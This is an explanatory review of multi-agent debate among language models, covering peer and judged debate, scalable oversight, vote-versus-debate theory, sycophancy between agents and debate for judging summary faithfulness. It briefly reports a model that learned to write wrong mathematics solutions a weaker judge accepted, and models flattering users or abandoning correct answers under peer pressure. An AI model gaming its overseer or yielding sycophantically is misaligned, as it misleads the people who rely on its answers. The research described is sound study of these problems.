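# Initial stance and sycophancy in debates among language models, and their effect on judging summaries

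## How a debate among language models works, and what it means to judge a summary

In multi-agent debate, several language models, called agents, each answer a question, read what the others wrote and answer again. At the end, a rule turns their answers into a single result. The agents are often copies of one model, which can give different answers to the same question because a language model picks its words partly at random. Researchers use debate to raise accuracy on mathematical and factual questions, to supervise models whose work people cannot easily check, and to grade text, including summaries. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found no widely accepted definition of debate.

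The outcome of a debate depends largely on each agent's initial position and how readily the agent drops it when others disagree.

### Debate among peers

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the protocol that much later work starts from. First, each agent works alone and writes a starting answer to the question, including its reasoning. A program then sends each agent the other agents' answers, with a request to take them into account and give an updated answer. One pass over all the agents is a round, and the debate runs for up to a fixed number of rounds.

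Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formally define the step in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. In round *t*, an agent answers using the question and every agent's answer from round *t* − 1, including its own. The agents get no calculator, search engine or new document, so any improvement in a round must come from reading what the other agents wrote or from trying the question again.

Du and colleagues relied on the agents to agree by the end of the debate, and in their tests the agents almost always did. Wynn and colleagues follow the same design but take a majority vote over the last round's answers. Majority voting is now the most common way to decide the result, and Motger and colleagues found it in 46.4% of the 97 debate designs that specified a rule for doing so.

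Suppose a shop cuts the price of a 200-dollar coat by 20 percent and later raises the reduced price by 20 percent. Three agents each answer what the coat costs now, then debate. The right answer is 192 dollars, because the cut brings the price to 160 dollars and 20 percent of 160 is 32. The tempting wrong answer is 200. The debate could go two ways from the same starting answers.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Majority vote |
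|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting answers | 192 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| One debate, round 1 | 192 | 192 | 200 | 192 |
| One debate, round 2 | 192 | 192 | 192 | 192 |
| Another debate, round 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Another debate, round 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

In the debate that ends well, B reads A's working, finds the mistake in its own and changes its answer, and C follows a round later. In the other debate, A sees that two peers have answered 200 and gives up its correct answer. Even in the first debate, C may have switched to 192 only because two peers had given that answer by round 2, just as A switched to 200 in the second.

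Early results were encouraging. Du and colleagues ran three agents on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and gave them 100 arithmetic expressions and 100 grade-school word problems. On arithmetic, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote without debate got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On the word problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, but the gap between voting and debate there is about the size of the margin of error on either figure. Debate also takes more computation, since every agent answers again in each round.

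Du and colleagues also found that some debates converged on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed. The researchers called the agents "agreeable" and found that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Debate also does not always beat a plain vote. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Wynn and colleagues found lower accuracy after debate in all ten groups of models they tried, though the drop was under one point in some groups.

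### Debate before a judge

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had two agents debate and a judge, a model outside the debating group, decide the final answer. The affirmative side states its view. The negative side is told that it disagrees and has to give reasons and its own answer. After each round, the judge ends the debate if it decides that the correct solution has come up. If three rounds pass without one, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript.

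They built the disagreement in because of what they saw when a model reviewed its own work: once it had settled on an answer, it rarely moved, right or wrong. One of their test questions asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle of three times its radius. Intuition suggests 3, and a model that checked its own reasoning confirmed 3. In the debate, the negative side pointed out that the trip around the larger circle adds a turn, and the judge settled on 4, which is correct. On 200 questions with traps of this sort, GPT-3.5 alone scored 26.0%, with self-review 27.5% and with debate 37.0%. (GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 51.0% without any debate.)

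Language models may also be biased as judges. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it favored GPT-4 by 136 to 52 when GPT-4 argued the negative and by 120 to 77 when GPT-4 argued the affirmative. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the judge's own model, though GPT-4 was also the better debater, which may explain part of the margin.

### Debate for oversight

The idea of debating before a judge is older than either protocol. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, a problem now called scalable oversight. In their zero-sum game, two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner.

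Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. One agent proposes Alaska, the other Bali. The first replies that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human only has to judge the point where the argument ends, without surveying every reason for and against each place. This depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

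Peer debate aims at a better answer, so it needs agents that change their minds when they meet a better argument. Debate for oversight aims to help a judge who is weaker than the debaters. An agent that gives way in this kind of debate is no use to the judge, and in Irving and colleagues' game it loses.

In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Many later experiments assign the answers instead. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) makes this change explicitly. The format used in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) also swaps the two answers between the debaters, so that a judge's preference for whoever comes first does not decide the outcome.

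Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement about a little-known technology and another defend a false one. They instructed the debaters to keep to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward a shared position. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. Judges who heard an advocate for only one answer did not improve. Results were mixed when weaker language models judged. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) had already reported that debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone on tasks where the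 debaters had no text that the judge lacked.

The judge's verdict can also serve as a training signal, as Irving and colleagues intended. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when a critic argued against the model's solutions.

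### Starting answers and assigned stances

An agent can therefore get its opening position in two ways. A starting answer is the agent's own, given before it sees any peer's answer. An assigned stance is one the designer assigns, regardless of what the agent would have answered. The term "initial stance" covers both. Liang and colleagues combine the two, since their affirmative side gives a starting answer and their negative side is told to oppose it.

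The difference matters because an agent's own starting answer is evidence. If three agents each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent, their majority answer is right 78% of the time. Copies of one model tend to share their errors, so the real gain is usually smaller. If a designer instead assigns two agents the stance that a summary is faithful and two others the stance that it is not, those stances provide no evidence about the summary, and half the agents start out wrong whatever the truth is. Assigning stances does produce a case for each side, including a side that no agent would have taken by itself. Motger and colleagues note, however, that assigned positions can impose a conflict on a task that has none.

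An agent that abandons a correct starting answer discards information, while one that abandons an assigned stance may only have stopped arguing for a position it was told to defend.

### Sycophancy, from users to peers

Agents can change their answers for bad reasons, and the best studied of these is sycophancy. The term first meant a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in training. Developers tune assistants on human feedback. People compare two responses and mark the one they prefer, and training moves the model toward the preferred kind. Sharma and colleagues described pairs of responses by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the preference. All else equal, people were more likely to prefer a response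 that matched the user's beliefs.

More recently, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Human feedback does encourage agreement in some cases, but much of this may be harmless.

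In the protocol of Du and colleagues, an agent receives its peers' answers in a user message, the same way it would receive a person's opinion. A model that has learned to go along with users may well go along with peers too. Du and colleagues suspected that training on instructions or human feedback had made their agents agreeable, though they did not test this. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) later extended the concept to agents, defining sycophancy between them as, roughly, excessive agreement at the expense of the task. This matters in practice because debate works through disagreement, and if the agents agree too early, the extra agents add computation and little else. However, agreement alone does not prove sycophancy, since peer debate is meant to let agents adopt a peer's better answer.

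### Faithful summaries

Summaries are a natural subject for debate because checking one means arguing over what a text supports, and there is usually no answer key. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator that assigns opposing stances to its agents. The paper calls a summary faithful only if the source document entails it, meaning that every claim in the summary follows from the document. Factuality is a different standard, under which world knowledge can also support a claim.

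A summary can be faithful to its document without being true, or true without being faithful. Suppose a newspaper article says that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1936, when it actually opened in 1937. A summary that repeats 1936 is faithful but false, while one that changes the date to 1937 without comment is true but unfaithful. Language models are prone to writing unfaithful summaries because they retain a lot of information from training and can add claims, true or false, that the document never makes.

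Errors of faithfulness are easy to miss in good prose. If a summary of a council meeting states that the mayor objected to the budget, when the minutes show that the treasurer did, the sentence still reads well, and a reader can only catch the error by checking the minutes. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE count the words that a summary shares with a reference text, so one wrong name barely changes the score. Language models are better evaluators, but Koupaee and colleagues report that they too miss a large portion of the errors and that fluent writing often misleads them. Yet when the same models are told that a summary is unfaithful, they can produce correct arguments against it that they did not find otherwise, which is the reason for assigning them stances in a debate.

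### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator of summaries can raise a false alarm or miss an error, and the usual measures count these two failures separately. As in a medical test, "positive" means that something is wrong, so a positive summary is one that contains an error.

- The false positive rate is the share of faithful summaries that the evaluator marks as unfaithful.
- The false negative rate is the share of unfaithful summaries that the evaluator passes as faithful.
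- Balanced accuracy is 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2.

Suppose 10 of 100 summaries are unfaithful, which is about the proportion in one of the news collections that Koupaee and colleagues use. An evaluator that passes every summary is right 90 times out of 100. Its false positive rate is 0% and its false negative rate is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss. A second evaluator catches 7 of the 10 unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 faithful ones. Its false negative rate is 3/10, or 30%, and its false positive rate is 18/90, or 20%, so its balanced accuracy is 75%, even though it is right only 79 times out of 100.

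Balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight, which a user may not want. Of the 25 summaries that the second evaluator flags, 18 are fine. That many false alarms would be a nuisance in a newsroom but perhaps acceptable in a hospital. Koupaee and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far an evaluator's labels agree with those of human annotators beyond what chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance.

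## How the agents' starting answers shape the result

A program could simply take a majority vote of the agents' starting answers. Debating further is worth the extra computation only if it produces a better result than that vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave a mathematical reason to expect that it often won't. In much of the later theoretical work, researchers try to identify which assumption in that argument would have to be dropped for debate to do better.

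### Debate as counting

Choi and colleagues describe an agent's leanings by giving each possible answer a positive number, which works like a count of past observations. On a yes-or-no question, for example, an agent might have a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Its overall chance of giving an answer is that answer's count divided by the total, here 6/10 for the right answer. Choi and colleagues call this chance the agent's belief in the answer.

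A round of debate is then just addition. Each agent looks at everyone's previous answer, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave it:

new counts = old counts + tally of the answers seen

Bayes' rule prescribes this update if the answers are independent draws from the distribution the agent is unsure about. The update doesn't depend on the arguments behind the answers, so an answer from a flawless derivation and a lucky guess each add one to the count.

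If three agents all start with counts (6, 4), each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. After one round, each agent's total count rises from 10 to 13.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New counts | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | (9, 4) | 0.692 |
| 2 | 43.2% | (8, 5) | 0.615 |
| 1 | 28.8% | (7, 6) | 0.538 |
| 0 | 6.4% | (6, 7) | 0.462 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by probability, is exactly 0.6. A quicker way to get this is to take the expected number of right answers, 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and calculate (6 + 1.8)/13 = 0.6. More generally, if an agent with total count *S* and belief *p* sees *n* answers, each right with probability *p*, its expected new belief is (*pS* + *pn*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

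This process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the usual example. Since the result holds for every round, the expected belief after ten rounds is still 0.6, though the belief in any single debate can end up far above or below that.

A majority vote over the same starting answers is right whenever at least two of the three agents are, which happens 64.8% of the time. That is almost five points better than the average agent, whose accuracy doesn't improve after a round of debate. A vote taken after the round is right 64.6% of the time, slightly less than before, because the agents have now seen the same answers and tend to be right or wrong together.

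Choi and colleagues also prove that voting becomes more reliable as the group grows, as long as the right answer is the most likely single answer, even if it gets fewer than half the votes. Their guarantee applies only to groups of more than *K*/Δ² agents, where *K* is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that means more than 100 agents. A second bound covers small groups whose agents are each right more than half the time, but for the three agents above it gives a lower bound of only 5.8%. The support for voting in groups of three or five therefore comes from direct calculation and experiments.

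The martingale result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees. Identical agents that all see one another always meet this condition, because they keep adding the same tally to the same counts. Three agents in a line, where the end agents see only the middle one, can break it after one round. In Choi and colleagues' example, their beliefs become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, so the middle agent's 0.4 no longer matches the three agents' average of about 0.38. Agents that differ in ability can also break the condition, though the group's pooled belief may still be a martingale if everyone sees everyone and all the total counts are equal.

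### The vote against the debate in experiments

Choi and colleagues tested five copies each of two small open models on arithmetic, school word problems, medicine, formal logic, two sets of everyday reasoning questions, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two responses. The table gives average accuracy in percent for debates in which every agent sees every other agent's answers.

| | One agent | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds | Vote without debate |
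|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 76.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.3 | 67.6 | 72.4 |

The averages make debate among the Qwen agents look worse than it was, because most of the gap comes from arithmetic, where voting got 99.0% and two rounds of debate got 76.0%. Over the other six tests the two methods were nearly equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, voting was still about 2.5 points ahead without arithmetic. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the tests, debate and voting were never more than two points apart. There is good evidence that debate seldom beats voting by much, but weaker evidence that it generally does harm.

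The theory predicts that the average agent's accuracy will stay level from round to round. Qwen agents stayed at 80.2% over five rounds on the medical questions, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Choi and colleagues describe the curves as essentially flat, but a drop of about nine points is larger than the counting model predicts, and it may mean that wrong answers were more persuasive than right ones on that test.

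Choi and colleagues also found that the way a program extracts the final answer can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On school word problems, using the extraction method of Du and colleagues, a single agent scored 66.2%, voting 67.0% and debate 75.3%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, a single agent scored 87.1%, voting 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Some of the early advantage of debate may have come from formatting.

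In one variant of the debate, an agent that gave a correct answer in any round had to keep it. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 82.9%, which means that agents often abandoned correct answers, or could have persuaded others by keeping them. The variant needs the answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. A usable substitute has agents keep an answer that matches the previous majority. It reached 76.3% after two rounds, still a little below the plain vote.

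### When debate can beat the vote

Hu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set the two theories side by side. Hu and colleagues suppose that a hidden concept, roughly an understanding of the problem, lies behind each response. An agent reads its peers' responses, works out which concept probably produced them, and answers accordingly. The weight it gives to a concept is proportional to

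prior probability of the concept × fit with the question × fit with each peer's response

The last factor makes the theory differ from a simple count of answers, because a response that would be very unlikely under any mistaken concept can outweigh several responses that fit the right and wrong concepts about equally well. Hu and colleagues call such a response a correct seed. Having one among the starting answers raises the expected accuracy in the next round, and under some further conditions the debate ends up more accurate than the initial vote.

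In the example of the discounted coat, the agent that answers 192 dollars shows that 20 percent of the reduced price is only 32 dollars. If the votes are simply counted, that answer loses two to one. Under Hu and colleagues' theory, it can win, because the agent's working would make little sense if the price had really returned to 200 dollars.

The disagreement is mostly about whether agents can recognize good reasoning. Hu and colleagues make optimistic assumptions about this. They assume that once the concept is fixed, an agent's next response doesn't depend on what its peers wrote, which rules out copying an answer merely because others gave it. They also treat responses as independent evidence, although copies of one model often make the same mistake.

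Yoa and colleagues conclude that debate helps in some situations and is neutral in others, and they built a system meant to distinguish the two. A leading agent first answers alone. It then consults other agents, one at a time, only if the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest uncertainty. Since information flows only toward the leader, the condition behind the martingale generally no longer holds. That removes a reason to expect no gain, but any gain still depends on the other agents providing useful information.

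### Training agents to judge what they read

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, kept the counting model and added a term for what an agent works out for itself while reading the debate, which they call private critique:

new counts = old counts + critique + weight × tally of the answers seen

Suppose critique adds two units to the counts (6, 4) of the earlier example. An agent with no insight would on average put 1.2 of them behind the right answer, so its expected belief would stay at 0.6. For an agent that puts 1.6 behind the right answer, expected belief rises to (6 + 1.6 + 1.8)/(10 + 2 + 3), or about 0.627. For an agent whose critique favors wrong answers, expected belief falls by the same arithmetic, so the critique term could also describe the decline on formal logic.

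The gains shrink as the debate goes on. An agent's total count grows every round, so a critique of the same quality shifts its belief less each time, and the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The agents also read the same texts and their answers become more alike, which makes the final vote less informative. Liu and colleagues put the effective number of voters at *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between answers, so five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent voters. This would explain why many debates improve for a round or two and then get worse.

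To improve critique, researchers had a model write several solutions to a mathematics problem, picked two that reached different answers, and had the model solve the problem again after reading both. Training rewarded correct answers on the first attempt and on the second. The researchers then ran one-round debates among five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base. With ordinary training for solving problems alone, voting averaged 54.2% across four tests and debate averaged 53.6%. With the new training, voting averaged 56.7% and debate 61.6%.

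This is fairly direct evidence that agents' weakness at judging one another's work is what holds debate back, at least in mathematics. The size of the effect is less certain, because debate beat the vote by only 0.2 points after training on the largest test, which had 500 problems, and most of the average gain came from three competition sets with 40 problems or fewer.

### Confidence and diverse starting answers

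Agents could also weight one another's answers by how sure each agent is. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, had each agent rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and proved that if more confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer goes up. Such a process is called a submartingale. In the three-agent example, if every right answer counted 1.2 and every wrong one 0.8, the expected belief after a round would be about 0.62 instead of 0.6.

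Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good outputs, to train agents to state realistic confidence and to use their peers' confidence scores.

They also tried to improve the starting answers. Their program draws ten candidate answers and picks five that include as many distinct answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates with at least one correct starting answer from 79.2% to 91.0%. Hu and colleagues' theory requires this kind of condition.

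But picking for variety can also turn a correct majority into a minority. If seven of ten candidates are right and the other three are wrong in three different ways, a selection of five will include all three wrong answers and at most two right ones. Five candidates drawn at random would include 3.5 right ones on average. The agents then have to debate their way to the answer that a vote among all ten would have picked. Zhu and colleagues' proof that diversity helps doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers rises.

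Their results for Qwen, in percent, show both effects.

| Test | Vote | Debate with diverse starting answers | Debate with confidence | Debate with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 90.8 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 93.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8 | 83.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 76.4 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| GPQA, hard science questions | 33.5 | 33.4 | 35.0 | 36.1 |

Diverse starting answers alone raised accuracy by almost three points on everyday questions but lowered it by two across the 57 subjects. Debate with both diverse starting answers and confidence scores beat the vote on all four tests, by between half a point and 2.6 points. Some of this gain may come from the extra training. When Zhu and colleagues gave agents diverse starting answers and trained them to choose among answers without confidence scores, Qwen reached only 89.3% on the word problems, but Llama scored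 89.1%, about the same as the 89.0% it scored with confidence scores.

In ordinary debates, more varied starting answers are only very weakly correlated with improvement (0.07 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama, over 26,624 debates per model). Hard questions produce more varied starting answers, and debate tended to help more on those questions.

### Majorities and the agents outside them

*Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), by Estornell and Liu, examines what happens when the starting answers lack variety. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of the findings, debate among agents that are too alike soon stops changing anything and falls back on the initial majority. Choi and colleagues add that this can happen even when the majority holds a common misconception. Estornell and Liu addressed the problem by removing redundant answers during the debate.

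Some of this pull comes from counting answers alone. In the earlier example, when one agent answers correctly and its two peers do not, that agent's belief falls from 0.6 to 0.538. The agent could give way without any social instinct, just by failing to allow for the chance that both peers made the same mistake for the same reason.

Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied majorities under controlled conditions in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*. They gave agents logic puzzles in which they had to work out which players were knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, or spies, who may do either. Most teams combined three different models of unequal strength. The agents first proposed a full solution, then discussed the players one at a time and could revise their view of each after hearing the arguments.

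Debate raised the share of four-player puzzles that the team solved by majority vote from 17.3% to 69.3%, and the share of eight-player puzzles from 3.3% to 36.0%. Individual agents also improved, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the four-player puzzles, so the gain doesn't come only from the stronger model that broke ties in the final vote.

These teams violate the martingale's assumptions, since their members differ in ability and the puzzles let an agent check an argument step by step. The vote was also a weak baseline. Before the debate, it solved fewer puzzles than the average agent did alone, as one would expect if two weak solvers often outvoted a strong one. The debate also had every agent reconsider each player. Without a self-reflection control, in which agents answer again without seeing any peer's response, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the other agents' arguments and how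 much from the extra attempts.

Wu and colleagues then fitted a regression to 745 debates to see which conditions went with a better final result.

- The accuracy of the starting answers mattered most. A team that began with 10 percentage points more of the roles right ended about 6 points higher, other things equal.
- Debates that began without a clear majority ended 8.5 points higher.
- Each additional agent went with a gain of 6.6 points, but the larger teams were made by adding the strongest model, so size and strength are hard to separate.
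- More rounds, a different order of discussion and visible confidence scores made no clear difference.

Showing agents one another's confidence is therefore no substitute for the training that Zhu and colleagues gave their agents. The regression explained about 39% of the variation between debates.

An agent that began in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time, but one that began in a wrong majority usually stayed with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke away in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.6% of cases in one of its teams. Wu and colleagues attribute the low rates to majority pressure. Question difficulty may also be part of the reason, since agents tend to be wrong together on hard questions, which an agent might well get wrong again on its own.

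When agents did overturn a wrong majority, the final score rose more than with any other kind of change. Wu and colleagues also had another model rate the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time. For agents that didn't, the rate was mostly below 55%. The rater was also a language model, so its ratings are not independent proof that the agents followed good reasoning.

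### Opinions that hardly move

The findings above concern questions with right answers, but Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, examined how debate affects positions on questions without them. The study used 50 questions from international opinion surveys, on subjects such as trust in universities, trade with China and the morality of suicide, each with a fixed list of options.

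Qian set up committees of two or three members. Some used only GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol), and some mixed Terra with two models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each member first chose an option and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. The members then replied to one another for four or five turns. For each turn, a member got an instruction to look for common ground or to attack weaknesses in every position, or got no instruction about tone.

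Along with its reply, each member reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering, which option it now chose, and its position. The other members saw only the reply, so Qian could compare what members told each other with what they would answer.

Committee members reported strong agreement far more often under the friendly instruction (70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the committee) than under the hostile one (9.5% to 19.3%). With no instruction the range was 64.7% to 92.4%, so these models mostly agreed with each other by default. Only 9 of 7,797 replies reported strong disagreement. In pairs under hostile instructions, copies of Terra mostly shifted to qualified agreement. They reported qualified disagreement in 12.0% of replies, compared with 43.7% for members of mixed committees.

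Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was not on any of the committees, read the replies without seeing the labels and gave the same label in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases. The members therefore wrote more critical replies, as well as choosing labels to suit the instruction.

In committees of two, members switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turn-to-turn comparisons. The switches were concentrated in turns where a peer had pushed back and the member then reported strong agreement with that peer. In those turns, members switched every time in the committees of GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in the mixed ones, though each type of committee had only 16 to 20 such turns. When members kept disagreeing after pushback, they switched at most 3.1% of the time.

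Qian could read the probability that Qwen and Inkling gave to each option. Qwen gave the option it would go on to choose an average probability of 45.9% before it had stated any answer in the discussion, and 93.0% once its own answer was part of the text it was reading. After that, arguments barely changed the probability, but they did affect how far Qwen endorsed the reasons it had written earlier. In exchanges where both sides reported qualified disagreement, its endorsement on a scale from 1 to 7 was 6.74 after neutral filler text and 5.81 after a peer's argument. Inkling's endorsement barely changed.

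**The debate as a whole.** Members ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the committee.

A debate can contain a good deal of criticism without any agent changing its answer. In one exchange, Terra and Inkling both completely rejected the claim that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Under the hostile instruction, Terra objected to Inkling's statement that university is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded the point and rewrote its reasons but kept its answer.

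Qian also tested whether members would change their option if their peers opposed them more strongly. In 300 cases, one member of a mixed pair was privately instructed to argue against the message it was answering, which in effect assigned it a stance for one turn. The other member then reported qualified disagreement in 76.0% of replies, compared with 25.7% without the instruction. It changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

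### Why the same kind of agent can yield and persist

This steadiness seems to conflict with the finding that agents on factual questions drop a right answer as soon as two peers give a wrong one. Some of the conflict arises because the figures cover different cases. Qian's 92.2% to 96.6% covers all comparisons, including those where the members started with the same option and had no other answer to adopt. The agents in Wu and colleagues' puzzles were just as steady when they began in a correct majority. A study of harmful flips, by contrast, covers agents that started with the right answer and usually had a peer who disagreed.

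This can't be the whole explanation, because members in the forced-opposition test met real resistance and still rarely changed position. The wording of the instructions may matter more. Choi and colleagues told their agents to use the others' opinions as advice for revising their own. Qian told members that they could keep their position and should not change it merely because they had to report it. An agent that follows instructions would yield more often under the first wording, regardless of how it assessed the arguments.

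The kind of question probably matters too. In arithmetic, a peer's working can expose a definite mistake, and confident working can seem to expose one even when the peer's answer is wrong. On a survey question, the members have already seen most of the relevant considerations. Qian makes this point about a case in which Terra did switch, from calling homosexuality "not a moral issue" to calling it morally acceptable. Inkling had pointed out how people ordinarily understand the survey question, which Terra's own reasoning had left out. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools so that they have something to tell each other, but did not test this.

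The models also differ. Choi and colleagues mainly used 2024 models with seven or eight billion parameters, while Qian used much newer ones. Separating these explanations would require running the same models under the same instructions on both kinds of question, and counting only the cases where the members gave different answers at the start.

In Qian's results, a friendly instruction made agents sound far more agreeable but barely changed their answers. Sycophancy is therefore hard to detect from what agents write to each other, because a measure of expressed agreement and a measure of changed answers could lead to opposite conclusions about the same debate.

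## Measuring sycophancy between debating agents

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy by counting how often agents abandoned correct answers and by having another language model read the debates and rate how sycophantic each agent seemed. They define sycophancy as excessive agreement but don't specify how much agreement is excessive, so in practice these measures determine what counts as sycophancy.

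### Four states and three measures

At any point in a debate, the group is in one of four states.

| | At least one agent is right | No agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agents agree | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
| The agents disagree | Positive disagreement | Negative disagreement |

In the discounted coat example, the agents start in positive disagreement, with answers of 192, 200 and 200 dollars. They end in positive agreement in the debate that goes well and in negative agreement in the one that goes badly.

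The disagreement collapse rate covers only debates that start in positive disagreement:

collapse rate = debates that start in positive disagreement and don't end in positive agreement / all debates that start in positive disagreement

The negative agreement rate describes a single agent. It measures how often the agent makes a harmful flip while others disagree with it:

negative agreement rate = times the agent gives up a correct answer during a disagreement / times it holds a correct answer during a disagreement

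GPT-5-mini reads the dialogue and scores an agent's sycophancy from 0 to 100. Its instructions describe sycophancy as changing a response to match other agents without independent reasoning, or putting agreement ahead of independent thinking. A score up to 20 means the agent reasons independently, and a score above 80 means it purely echoes others. When scoring a judge, GPT-5-mini is instructed to check whether the judge picked an agent's answer without properly evaluating it.

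Collapse rates sound alarming partly because they leave out most questions. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Yao and colleagues report a collapse rate of 62.67%. They also report that about 10% of cases started in positive disagreement and failed to reach positive agreement. The two figures fit together if the 10% is a share of all questions:

share of questions that start in positive disagreement = 0.10 / 0.6267 ≈ 0.16

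Out of 1,000 questions, about 160 began with the agents split and at least one of them right. About 60 of those ended in correct agreement, and the other 100 did not. Preventing every collapse could therefore raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and by less if the voting rule already counted some of the 100 as correct.

### The debates and their results

Yao and colleagues tested all three pairs and four trios that can be formed from two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each group debated questions from MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA for five rounds, with and without a judge. The researchers turned off Qwen's extended reasoning mode, and their prompts limited each explanation to 100 words.

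The agents began the debate with answers rather than assigned stances. In later rounds, they were prompted to use the other agents' solutions as additional advice. The judge had to pick one of the agents' answers, so it could not reach the correct answer if every agent was wrong at the end.

For two-agent debates on CommonsenseQA, the results include the following, in percent.

| Pair | Accuracy without a judge | Accuracy with a judge | Collapse rate without a judge | Collapse rate with a judge |
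|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 83.62 | 86.65 | 81.71 | 41.27 |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.00 | 86.49 | 80.41 | 35.51 |

Without a judge, pairs of agents had collapse rates of about 80% to 86%. Groups of three without a judge collapsed less often than pairs and were more accurate. Adding a judge also helped groups of three, but less than it helped pairs. Groups with two Qwen agents did better than groups with two Llama agents on both tests, although Llama has more than twice as many parameters. Llama agents also got higher sycophancy scores, as did agents debating copies of themselves.

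The paper's abstract links sycophancy to lower accuracy than a single agent achieves. Debate was less accurate in some settings, but three-agent debates often beat the single agent, and the body of the paper says that debates without a judge can do so. A reader of the abstract alone could easily conclude that debate generally made these models less accurate.

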